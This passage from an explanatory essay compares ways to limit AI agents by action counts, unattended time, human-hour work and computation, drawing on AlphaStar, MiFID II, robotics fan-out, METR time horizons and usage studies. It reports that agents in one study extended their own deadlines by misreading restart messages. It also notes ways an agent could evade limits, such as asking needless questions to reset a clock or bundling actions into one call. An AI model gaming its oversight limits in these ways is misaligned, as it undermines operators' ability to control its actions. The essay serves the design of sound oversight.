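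The filter can leave in many actions that aren't separate decisions. The highest human rate with Zerg was 4,199 actions a minute, and the highest effective rate was 4,166, or 69 a second, which is more decisions than anyone can make. The likely explanation, which Korzekwa describes, is that a player can hold down a key to repeat a command, and with the right settings the computer will send it more than 100 times a second. If each repetition turns another unit into a soldier, every repetition has an effect and so passes the filter.

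#### The later cap

For the later version of AlphaStar, Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind enforced a stricter limit of 22 non-duplicate actions per five-second window, using a program placed between AlphaStar and the game. This equals 264 actions a minute, but a per-minute limit of 264 would have let AlphaStar use them all in one five-second fight.

A footnote in DeepMind's October post, also called *AlphaStar* (2019), explains how the company counted actions. One AlphaStar action consists of selecting units, choosing what they should do and choosing a target. The game's counter can record this as up to three actions, so 264 AlphaStar actions could appear as 792. Moving the camera counted as one of the 22 actions, although the game doesn't count it. Duplicate actions didn't count toward the 22, which may be how AlphaStar once reached 1,192 on the game's counter while playing Zerg.

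DeepMind counted every action that passed through one point, except repeats excluded by a mechanical rule, without trying to decide which actions were effective. It counted over a short window and asked professionals whether the resulting limit felt fair. Wünsch, who advised the team and co-wrote the paper, thought it did. Under this limit, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of rated human players.

The team also trained versions of AlphaStar under other limits, in a simplified setting, and rated their playing strength.

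| Limit, compared with the standard one | Rating |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,145 |
| 25% | 1,419 |
| 50% | 1,536 |
| 100% | 1,540 |
| 200% | 1,411 |
| No limit | 1,392 |

Halving the limit made almost no difference, and removing it made AlphaStar weaker. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that a faster agent may have spent its training on perfecting small manoeuvres instead of learning a variety of strategies. The results come from one game and from agents that trained under their limits, so they don't show how a language-model agent would perform at work under a limit it hadn't trained with.

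#### Effective actions in the one-hour log

For the shop's agent, an effective action could be one that changes something outside the model. The log contains 48 of these: 40 edits, six emails, one script and one deployment. Counting only these lowers the rate from 5 actions a minute to 0.8 and gives the shopkeeper 252 fewer actions to think about.

This filter has its own gaps. Reading a customer's address changes nothing, but it can be the first step towards sending it to the wrong person. DeepMind's rule about duplicates would be worse here, because sending a customer the same email twice or charging a card twice is harmful, unlike selecting the same soldier twice in a game.

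### A legal threshold

Financial law uses a count to decide which firms have to follow stricter rules. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2017) applies to investment firms, including those that trade automatically by computer. Under Article 19, a firm has a high message rate if it sends at least two messages (orders, quotes or cancellations) a second for any single financial instrument, such as one company's shares, or at least four a second across all instruments on a trading venue. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reported both numbers when the Commission proposed them.

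Crossing the threshold is legal. It is one of three features that together make a firm a high-frequency trader under MiFID II, the EU directive that the regulation supplements. The others are equipment designed to minimise delays and a system that places orders without a person deciding on each one. A high-frequency trader must keep accurate, time-ordered records of all its orders, including cancelled ones, and give them to the regulator on request. A firm that trades only with its own money may be exempt from authorisation as an investment firm, but it loses that exemption if it is a high-frequency trader.

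A similar rule for agents could require anyone whose agent exceeds a certain rate to keep full logs and have a person on call. A crude measure does less damage as a trigger for these requirements than as a cap, because a mistake leads to unnecessary record-keeping rather than a blocked action.

*High frequency algorithmic trading technique*, the British version of the article, applies the threshold to messages sent "on average". A firm that averages one message a second over an hour is well below the threshold, even if it sent all 3,600 in a single minute. An average may be acceptable for deciding who must keep records, but it would be useless for stopping a sudden burst.

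The right number also depends on the field. Two messages a second is 24 times the rate of the shop's agent, which could do serious damage without coming near that rate. Markus Ferber, who led the European Parliament's work on MiFID II, welcomed the proposed definition but warned that poor calibration would undermine the rules. Some exchanges charge for excess messages or slow down orders, and a later section looks at whether this helps.

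### Separate limits for different actions

The main objection to counting is that it treats all actions as equal. Suppose the shopkeeper limits the agent to 300 calls an hour, the number it made in the log. The agent could use all 300 to run scripts like the one that overwrote 5,000 customer records. At nine seconds each, these would take 45 minutes and could require 75,000 person-minutes of repair, compared with 330 in the log. The count also falls when the agent combines many actions into one call (see the regrouping argument), so a strict limit may encourage larger actions.

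A partial solution is to limit each kind of action separately, as AgentCore allows for tools and GitHub does for starting agents. The shopkeeper could leave file reading unlimited and allow 40 edits, six emails, one script and one deployment an hour. The agent in the log could work as before, but if its actions stayed the same size, the most repair work it could cause in an hour would fall from 75,000 person-minutes to 330.

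Separate limits also remove the delay in the earlier example, where a bucket made the agent take 46 minutes to read its files. Reading no longer uses up credit that the agent needs for other actions.

This kind of counting needs judgement, because someone has to choose the categories and the numbers. The shopkeeper must decide that an email deserves a tighter limit than an edit. But the shopkeeper decides this once, in advance, and the program can then apply the decision to every action without judging any of them. Microsoft's software could take the idea further, since it lets operators deduct more than one unit of credit for a request.

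Actions in the same category can still differ in size. The one permitted script could overwrite 50,000 records instead of 5,000, and one email could go to every customer. The limit should apply to the number of records changed and people emailed. Limiting recipients is easy if the agent must send email through a tool that takes a list of them, because the program can count the names before sending anything.

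This is much harder if the agent has a general tool for running programs. The shop's agent might use the same tool for its twelve harmless test runs and for the script that overwrites the records. A limit on that tool would apply equally to both, and trying to work out in advance what each script would do goes beyond counting.

GitHub avoids much of this difficulty by giving its agents read-only access to the projects they work on. To post a comment or start a workflow, an agent has to submit a request to a separate system, which checks it, records it and applies the limits. The agent can still run any program inside its own workspace, but it can't use those programs to get around the count. A shop could do the same by giving its agent a copy of the customer database and requiring a separate request for each change to the real one, so that the script's 5,000 changes would count as 5,000 actions.

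Duration needs a separate limit too, because an agent can start a program with one call and leave it running for hours while the count stays at one. GitHub stops an agent's work after 20 minutes by default, regardless of how many actions it has taken.

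## Second view: measure how long the agent runs without a person

GitHub's 20-minute stop depends only on time. On the second view, time is the right basis for a limit because a mistake can keep doing damage until a person next checks on the agent. Whoever sets the limit also doesn't have to define what counts as an action or monitor every tool the agent can reach.

### Neglect time and fan-out

Robotics researchers worked on this idea in the early 2000s, when they wanted one person to run several robots at once. Olsen and Goodrich proposed measuring a robot's autonomy by its neglect time in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) defined neglect time as the expected time a person can ignore a robot before its performance drops below a chosen threshold, in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*. Interaction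 time is how long the person then needs to return the robot to its best performance, including the time spent working out what it has been doing.

While one robot runs alone, the person can attend to others. The number of others that fit is the neglect time divided by the interaction time, and adding the first robot gives the fan-out, the number of robots one person can run:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1.

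Crandall and colleagues treat this as an upper bound for identical robots that work independently. In a mixed team, each robot's neglect time must be long enough for the person to deal with all the others.

In the one-hour log, the agent works alone for 40 minutes and then for 20, so the mean unattended run is 30 minutes. If each contact takes five minutes of the shopkeeper's attention, the fan-out is 30 ÷ 5 + 1 = 7. Seven agents would need 35 minutes of attention in every 35-minute cycle, leaving the shopkeeper no time to serve customers. Some agents would also have to wait, since their requests for help wouldn't be evenly spaced.

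*Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) uses a slightly different formula, activity time divided by interaction time. Activity time runs from a person's command until the robot stops making progress or gets a new command. The two formulas give the same result if the robot keeps working while the person interacts with it, as a car keeps moving while someone steers. The shop's agent stops to wait for its answer, so on average only six of the seven agents would be working at any moment.

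The log shows how long the shopkeeper actually ignored the agent, which may differ from neglect time, the length of time the shopkeeper could have ignored it. Olsen and Wood found the same difference when they first estimated neglect time by placing simulated robots at random in a maze and timing how long each ran before it arrived or got stuck. The estimates were too high because real users saw dead ends coming and stepped in early, or set short goals when they didn't trust the robot. Users also sometimes watched a robot that was working well alone. Activity time was easier to observe and fitted the results better.

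In the main experiments, people competed for cash prizes by searching mazes with 18 simulated robots. They kept an average of 1.5 robots active when the robots stopped at every obstacle. When the robots could plan a route around nearby obstacles, people kept an average of 5.1 active, or 9.1 if the maze had fewer obstacles.

Olsen and Wood then changed only the robots' speed. The table below shows the results for a robot that bounces off obstacles. The last column is speed multiplied by activity time, which gives the approximate distance covered per command.

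| Speed | Activity time | Robots active at once | Distance per command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13.5 | 4.4 | 41 |
| 6 | 9.6 | 3.1 | 58 |
| 9 | 5.8 | 2.0 | 52 |
| 12 | 4.4 | 1.8 | 53 |
| 15 | 4.0 | 1.6 | 61 |

The fastest robots ran alone for 70% less time than the slowest, but traveled about 50% farther on each command. Olsen and Goodrich had already noticed that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time, even if the robot is no better at its job.

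### How long coding agents run

Anthropic's study of autonomy applies a similar measure to Claude Code. The study times each turn from when the model starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. This is activity time in Olsen and Wood's terms, since the user may be watching throughout.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months, but the longest turns grew. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports about four turns in a typical session, so a turn that long comes up roughly once in 250 sessions, and the shop's 40-minute run would be unusual.

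The rise was smooth, without the jumps at each model release that would be expected if better models were the only cause. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users were also coming to trust the tool and giving it more ambitious jobs. The longest turns then became somewhat shorter from mid-January. The number of users doubled around that time, and people may have gone back from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work, but the company can't separate these effects.

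Later figures are higher. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, puts the 99.9th percentile for Claude Code at 55 minutes. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* puts it at 94 minutes, with a median of one minute. Jellyfish's formula can't give less than one minute, so its median is compatible with Anthropic's 45 seconds. The three sources cover different users, so the rise from 45 to 55 to 94 minutes isn't a reliable trend.

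Some of Jellyfish's longest runs also contained little work. One agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build-and-test process to finish. Another repeated a scheduled check every ten minutes.

OpenAI's *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) added up the hours that each person's agents ran in a day. The median OpenAI employee using Codex ran it for a total of 2.5 hours on 11 June 2026. At the 99th percentile, the daily total was about 71 hours, equivalent to three agents working around the clock. In one week, 28.6% of Codex users at OpenAI had five or more agents running at once at some point, while about two-thirds of outside users never had more than one. These counts include all running agents, whether or not anyone could keep up with them. They therefore don't measure fan-out, which requires every robot to stay above a performance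 threshold.

Much longer runs are possible. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents worked on five research projects for 6.5 to 11.7 active hours each before producing a first draft. They got no research advice and never asked for permission. Their only messages came from a managing agent, which restarted them after interruptions and passed on reviews. In three runs, an agent mistook an old restart message for a new one and extended its own deadline by up to 260 seconds. The study took all times from the managing agent's records. Anyone enforcing a time limit would also need a clock that the working agent can't adjust.

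#### When a run ends

Developers disagree on what ends a run. Johnston and colleagues include pauses of up to 30 minutes and drop longer ones, because an agent silent for that long is often waiting for its user. The coding tool Cursor has a "Longest Agent" figure that joins all requests to the model that start within an hour of each other, according to a reply to Artemonim's post on Cursor's forum, *The record for the longest-running agent on cursor.com/profile has not been updated*. By that rule, the shop's agent had a single 60-minute run, even though the shopkeeper answered a question in the middle. The same rule would split an agent's run in two if the agent waited two hours for a program to finish, even with no person involved.

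### Approvals and interruptions

Run length also doesn't show what the person was doing during the run. In Anthropic's study, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code take every action without approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers.

Anthropic's explanation is that people stop checking each action in advance and start watching for trouble. That fits both numbers, though experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Claude Code also required approvals by default at the time, so newcomers who approved everything by hand may not have changed the settings.

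Inside Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. People also supervise agents without interrupting them. *SWE-chat* found that users pushed back after about 46% of prompts, often by sending a correction once the agent had finished.

By mid-2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). When prompts did appear, users approved 97% of them, but they rejected 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presented.

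This matters for a time limit because someone has to decide which contacts restart the clock. If every approval does, a person who clicks "yes" once a minute without reading will keep all the unattended runs under a minute. An agent could also restart the clock by asking an unnecessary question. The shopkeeper's one answer in the log came immediately, so the shopkeeper may not have looked at the 200 or so calls before it.

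### Grading the person's role

An alternative to measuring how long the agent runs is to look at the person's role. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and sets out five levels.

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, with help from the agent on request |
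| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent leads |
| 4 | Approver | Steps in only when the agent is stuck or needs consent for something consequential |
| 5 | Observer | Can read the activity log and switch the agent off, but can't steer it |

Scales like this are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. It traces the levels back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely.

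The shop's agent is probably at level 3 or 4, depending on what it asks the shopkeeper. Asking which of two designs the shopkeeper prefers would suggest level 3, and asking for a missing password would suggest level 4. The level stays the same if the model writes twice as fast, which is an advantage over timing. The level also reflects the developer's choice, and Feng and colleagues stress that a developer can make even a very capable agent consult its user before every action.

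A level doesn't limit how much the agent does, though. A level 4 agent might get stuck after a minute or work all week without needing anyone. The user in this scheme can also be another AI agent, so a level 2 agent could collaborate closely with its user with no person involved.

Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body could issue autonomy certificates that state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. Adding a tool that can change a database, for instance, would mean applying again. To find an agent's level, testers would first run it on a set of tasks with no help. If it reached a required success rate, it would be at level 5. If not, they would add approvals, then advice, and so on until it reached that rate.

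This test has a weakness as the basis for a limit, because it measures how much help an agent needs to do well, which may differ from how much it asks for. A poor agent that never asks for help could be rated level 3, since it would fail the test alone and pass only with plenty of advice. In use, it would act without help like a level 5 agent and make many mistakes.

### What the clock leaves out

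The result for faster robots also applies to the shop. If the model writes twice as fast and the time saved is spread evenly, the unattended runs shrink from 40 and 20 minutes to 30 and 15. The mean falls from 30 minutes to 22.5, and the fan-out falls from 7 to 5.5. By this measure the agent has become less autonomous, although it still sends the same emails, asks the same single question and then runs the same script. If the shopkeeper enforces a stop every 40 minutes, the faster agent can make about 267 calls before each stop instead of 200. Five copies of the original agent working in parallel could make 1,000.

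Different agents can also take very different amounts of time to do the same work. In a preliminary study for *AgentTime* (2026), two coding agents had to recreate existing programs. Claude Opus 4.8 ran for 85 minutes on average and GPT-5.5 for 17.5, but their work passed similar shares of the tests, 65.1% and 60.5%.

Anthropic accepts much of this. It calls turn length an "imperfect proxy" for autonomy, citing faster models and subagents as reasons. But it argues that autonomy depends on the whole deployment, including the product and its users, rather than on the model alone, so it has to be measured in use. Interviews with developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) support this. Developers usually gave agents small tasks lasting up to about a minute when working on software that companies already depended on, while one developer let an agent work on prototypes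 for 20 to 25 minutes.

That is a good reason not to infer autonomy from laboratory tests of what a model can do. But it doesn't justify using turn length as a measure in the shop, where the product, the job and the shopkeeper stayed the same and only the writing speed changed.

Counting the agent's actions between contacts with a person, instead of the time, would remove the effect of model speed. Anthropic found that each prompt led to about 10 actions on average, with about five in typical novice sessions and 12 in expert ones. The shop's agent averages 150 calls per unattended run, however fast its model writes. But like any count of actions, this measure doesn't reflect how much each action does, and one call can overwrite 5,000 records.

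A time limit is more useful against slow damage. Suppose the shop's agent starts making bad edits at a random moment, and the shopkeeper checks its work at the end of each run. The moment has a two-thirds chance of falling in the 40-minute run, where the average wait for the next check is 20 minutes, and a one-third chance of falling in the other run, where the average wait is 10. The overall average wait is 16.7 minutes, and the longest possible wait is 40. At the log's rate of 40 edits an hour, the agent would make about 11 bad edits on average and 27 at most, which the shopkeeper could undo in under three minutes. The same limit would not have helped PocketOS, which lost its database in nine seconds.

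In one 40-minute run, the agent only reads files, about 369 of them, and leaves nothing to repair. In another run of the same length, it executes the script that overwrites the customer records, and undoing that alone could take 250 person-minutes. Both runs score 40 minutes, give the same fan-out and comply with the same limit.

The original idea of neglect time could have distinguished them, because it depends on how long performance stays acceptable. The shopkeeper can safely ignore an agent for the whole job if it only reads files, but shouldn't ignore it for even nine seconds if it is about to overwrite the customer records. Setting a suitable time for each job therefore requires some idea of what the agent might do and how bad that would be, which can't be learned from measuring time alone.

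## Third view: measure work in human hours, or the computation spent

Two agents that each run for 40 minutes can do very different amounts of work. On the third view, a limit should apply to the amount of work. This could be measured by output, in the hours a skilled person would need for the same job, or by input, in the computation the model uses.

### Time horizons

The usual measure of an AI model's ability in human hours is its time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of software tasks and gave the same tasks to AI agents. An agent's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks at which the agent succeeds half the time.

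To find that length, METR fits a curve to the agent's results on all the tasks:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and β (beta) sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. If β is 1, it is 33% for a task twice as long as the horizon and 80% for one a quarter as long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, came close to this pattern, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

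Horizons have grown quickly since then. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. In March 2026, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* reported about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR published its newest results that November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), crediting the news site The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that these results put recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a human work week, with horizons doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

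The long horizons are much less certain than the short ones. Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 and says not to take the 12-hour estimate literally, because the task set has few very long tasks and their human times are more often guesses. METR called any measurement above 16 hours on those tasks unreliable. The November update added longer tasks, but Faisal notes that their human times are mostly estimates too.

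Unlike most jobs, the tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring. In the update, METR tried some tasks that needed judgement. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

METR stresses that a horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent spends on it. An agent with a five-hour horizon might finish a five-hour task in one hour, or fail it in ten minutes. Turning the horizon into a rate also requires measuring the time the agent takes.

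### Speed-up

Speed-up is the number of hours a skilled person would need for the work, divided by the clock hours the agent took. For the one-hour log, it is 5 ÷ 1 = 5. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so 5 is a reasonable figure. Agents write code faster and take fewer actions, because they often get a program right on the first try and have less to look up.

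The speed-up depends on which person the agent is compared with. METR's testers are professionals who, like new hires, have never seen the project. If the shop's usual developer could do the logged work in three hours, the speed-up over that developer would be 3.

The measure also depends on whose time the work is divided by. In February 2026, a researcher at METR estimated how much time Claude Code had saved seven of its technical staff. A language model read 5,305 transcripts from January and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work. The researcher divided that by the time each person had spent, counting every ten-minute window in which the person typed at least one message. The ratios ranged from about 1.5 to 13.

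The shopkeeper would score 15 by that method, because typing the first request and answering one question fill two ten-minute windows, and five hours divided by 20 minutes is 15. The agent's own speed-up is still 5. The person with the highest score in METR's study averaged at least 2.3 main agents running at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52, so running several agents side by side may explain some of the difference.

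The researcher treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the real gain in productivity, because people pick tasks that suit the agent and use it for things they would otherwise have skipped. The estimates were also rough, typically within a factor of two or three of the human estimates, and the researcher had only 34 of those to check against. With errors that large, a limit set at a speed-up of 5 could stop an agent whose true speed-up was 2 and allow one whose true speed-up was 12.

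A newer METR experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), compares two models directly, which avoids having to estimate human times. Bravansky and Mahamud randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the later Claude Fable 5, and gave everyone eight hours to make the same program run faster. The people with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a small pilot, and the figure doesn't measure how either group would have done without AI.

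Gains on single tasks also lead to smaller gains for a whole organisation. According to Newsroom America, METR found that AI might be speeding up AI progress at Anthropic by a factor of two. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so the finding is hard for outsiders to assess.

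A more basic flaw in using speed-up to limit harm is that it counts only useful work. METR's method valued failed work at zero minutes, so an agent that spent an hour overwriting the wrong records would have a speed-up of 0 and would never reach a limit on speed-up.

### Failures per hour

A horizon and a speed-up together give a rough failure rate. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work that a task contains. Its chance of getting through t human hours is then

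chance of success = 2^(−t/h) = e^(−t × ln 2 ÷ h)

The horizon h works like a radioactive half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

In this model the agent fails at a rate of ln 2 ÷ h per human hour, where ln 2 is about 0.69. An agent with speed-up s gets through s human hours in each hour on the clock, so

failures per clock hour = speed-up × ln 2 ÷ horizon.

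If the shop's agent has a five-hour horizon, its rate is 5 × 0.69 ÷ 5 = 0.69 failures an hour. This is an average, and some hours would contain more than one failure, so the chance of failing in a given hour is less than 69%. The chance of an hour with no failures is e^(−0.69), or 50%, as expected for five human hours of work and a five-hour horizon.

| Agent | Time for the job | Speed-up | Failures per clock hour | Chance that the whole job succeeds |
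|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the log | 60 min | 5 | 0.69 | 50% |
| Model writes twice as fast | 45 min | 6.7 | 0.92 | 50% |
| Horizon of 40 hours | 60 min | 5 | 0.09 | 92% |

The faster model is no more likely to spoil the job, but it fits the same risk into less time.

The shopkeeper can also use the formula to estimate how often to check the agent. In Ord's model, an agent has a 90% chance of success on tasks about one-seventh as long as its horizon. For the shop's agent, that is 46 minutes of human work, which it does in nine minutes. If the shopkeeper wants at most a 10% chance that something has gone wrong since the last check, the agent should stop for a check every nine minutes instead of running for 40 minutes. For at most a 1% chance, it should stop every 52 seconds. An agent with a 40-hour horizon and the same speed-up could run for 73 minutes between checks at the 10% risk.

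This improves on a fixed time limit because the permitted run gets shorter when the agent speeds up and longer when it becomes more reliable. But "failure" here means only that the agent doesn't complete the task, whether the result is a missing feature or a lost database.

The shop's hour probably isn't a single task either. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because the problems don't depend on each other. If the logged work were ten separate half-hour jobs, the agent would have a 93% chance of getting each one right in Ord's model. It would still have only a 50% chance of getting all ten right, but on average it would get more than nine right.

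### Is the failure rate constant?

Ord's evidence was that his curve fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own curve did, though his has one adjustable number instead of two. His curve also predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is 0.32 times its 50% horizon. The measured ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 0.25, which is within the margin of error.

People didn't fit the pattern. They succeeded on about half of 90-minute tasks, so the pattern would imply a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but they managed over 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at recovering from mistakes. He also pointed out that mixing strong and weak performers could produce the same result.

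Later work found a similar pattern in AI agents. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), Hamilton fitted curves in which the failure rate falls as a task goes on, moderately for the leading models and steeply for people. Ord then changed his mind and concluded that agents' failure rates probably fall too.

Zhao shows that these curves can't settle the question. Suppose half of all tasks are safe for an agent and the other half carry a 50% chance of failure in every hour. The agent succeeds at 75% of tasks over one hour and 62.5% over two. The failure rate seems to drop from 25% in the first hour to 17% in the second, but it never changed within any task. It drops overall because the agent fails at many of the risky tasks early, which leaves mostly safe ones.

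METR's tasks seem to be mixed in this way. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Researchers can partly separate the difficulty of a task from what happens during it by comparing repeated runs of the same task. Zhao cites an anonymous paper that did this with METR's data and found that failure rates rise as a task goes on.

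Even that method assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a version of this assumption with chains of simple arithmetic, where each step used the previous answer. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when the chain had 24 steps, but in only 573 when the same 24 steps began a chain of 48. The accuracy of gpt-oss-20b fell by 31.5 percentage points when Zhao doubled its chain from 48 steps to 96. Much of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. Arithmetic chains are very different from office work, but the result suggests that a failure rate measured on short jobs may not apply to the start of a long one.

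An hour of human work may not be a consistent unit of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks barely get harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and then get steadily harder. In Ord's model, by contrast, a 30-minute task should be as risky as ten 3-minute tasks in a row.

So the rate probably isn't constant, and nobody has established which way it changes. Errors in the horizon matter more for the shop. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though they hardly changed the doubling time. For a five-hour horizon, the chance of a successful hour could then be anywhere from 20% to 74%.

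The gap between tests and real work could be larger still. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data from inside OpenAI and Google to estimate models' 80% horizon on real work, meaning the length of task they complete 80% of the time. Faisal gives Naam's results as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, while estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer. If the shop's agent had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, Ord's formula would give it a 1.5% chance of completing five human hours of work without a failure. With a horizon 33 times longer, the chance would be 88%. Naam is a critic of forecasts of fast AI progress, and staff may give models unusually messy work, but a shop's work is messy too. Measuring failures on the shop's own jobs would serve the shopkeeper better than taking a horizon from a chart.

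### Benchmarks that record time or steps

Many benchmarks report only whether an agent succeeded, but a few also show how its score changes with more time. In *RE-Bench* (2024), Wijk and colleagues at METR compared agents with human experts on seven AI research problems. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agents. Those agents are now long out of date, but the result shows why a single speed-up figure can mislead, since the agents reached modest results much faster than people but may never have reached the best ones.

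A newer example comes from OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer through its screen. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra took about 40 minutes a task and scored 72.6%, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes and scored 65.7%. Working through such tasks one after another, Astra would complete 1.09 an hour and fail 0.41, while GPT-5.6 Sol would complete 0.53 and fail 0.27. Astra is more reliable per task, but anyone fixing its failures would have 50% more of them to deal with every hour.

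An agent's step count can include wasted effort. For *OSWorld-Human* (2025), Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang worked out how people would do the tasks in the original OSWorld and compared agents with them. Even the best agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into eighty, so a long run may reflect errors rather than a large task. Measuring work in human hours has an advantage over counting actions or timing runs, because an agent's unnecessary steps don't count as more work.

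In most tests, the environment doesn't change while the agent thinks. Gaia2, a benchmark from Meta, keeps its simulated clock running, so messages arrive and deadlines pass in the meantime. When Meta introduced it in 2025, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had the best overall score, 42%, but failed the tasks that depended on timing. An agent running a shop also faces deadlines, and may lose a customer if it takes ten minutes to choose the perfect reply.

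None of these measures shows how much an agent changed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a run of 98 actions over 22 minutes that made only two changes in the outside world. The agent renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person.

### Tokens and computation

A judge has to estimate the human hours, often after the job is over, but the company that runs the model can measure computation by counting tokens as the model produces them. The shop's agent produces 83 tokens a second while it is writing, or an average of 42 a second over the whole hour.

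Tokens per second can change without any change in the model. Anthropic's fast mode, the paid option mentioned earlier, runs the same model up to 2.5 times faster. At full speed, it would cut the writing time in the log from 30 minutes to 12 and the whole job to 42 minutes. The speed-up would rise to 7.1 and the failure rate to 0.99 an hour. The total would stay at 150,000 tokens, so a cap on the total would not detect the change. A cap of 83 tokens a second would block fast mode but would not limit the speed of the tools, such as a script that overwrites 5,000 records in three seconds.

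Tokens from different models aren't equivalent, since a larger model does more arithmetic for each one. A model is made up of adjustable numbers called parameters, and a common rule of thumb is two arithmetic operations per token for each parameter in use. If the shop's model uses 100 billion parameters, it performs 200 billion operations per token, or about 1.7 × 10¹³ a second while writing.

#### Ten bits a second

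A more ambitious idea is to measure the information in an agent's actions, which would put people and machines on one scale. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that people's actions carry about 10 bits a second. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options.

They count the possible actions that matter to a task and ignore irrelevant variation, such as how hard a typist hits each key. A fast typist writes 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits a second. An expert looks at a scrambled Rubik's cube for about 5.5 seconds and then solves it blindfolded. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits, which over 5.5 seconds is about 12 bits a second. They estimate that the senses take in about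 a billion bits a second.

At about four characters per token and one bit per character, the shop's model writes roughly 330 bits a second, 33 times the human rate. Most of that text is the model's intermediate working, which changes nothing outside the model. Its behaviour is the 300 tool calls. If each file it reads is one of 1,024 equally likely choices, each choice carries 10 bits. At 240 such choices in an hour, the rate is less than one bit a second. The same agent could therefore be far above or far below the human rate, depending on what counts as behaviour.

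The figure also depends on how well the observer can predict the agent. If the agent always chooses the likeliest token, someone with an exact copy of the model and the same prompt could predict every word, so the output would carry no information to that observer. The measure is a poor guide to harm, because the choice of whether to delete a database carries at most one bit.

#### A cap on operating computation

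Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposes limits on computation in his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He would cap the computation used to train a model at 10²⁷ operations and the rate at which a model may run at 10²⁰ operations a second. The second cap limits how fast a very capable system can work, or how many copies of it can work at once.

Aguirre argues that computation is something governments could realistically control. A handful of companies make the most advanced chips, the data centres that house them are large and use a lot of electricity, and manufacturers could design chips to report or restrict how they are used. An inspector wouldn't have to read anyone's emails or decide what counts as an action. Unlike a time limit, a limit on computation also accounts for copies, since five copies of an agent use five times the computation of one.

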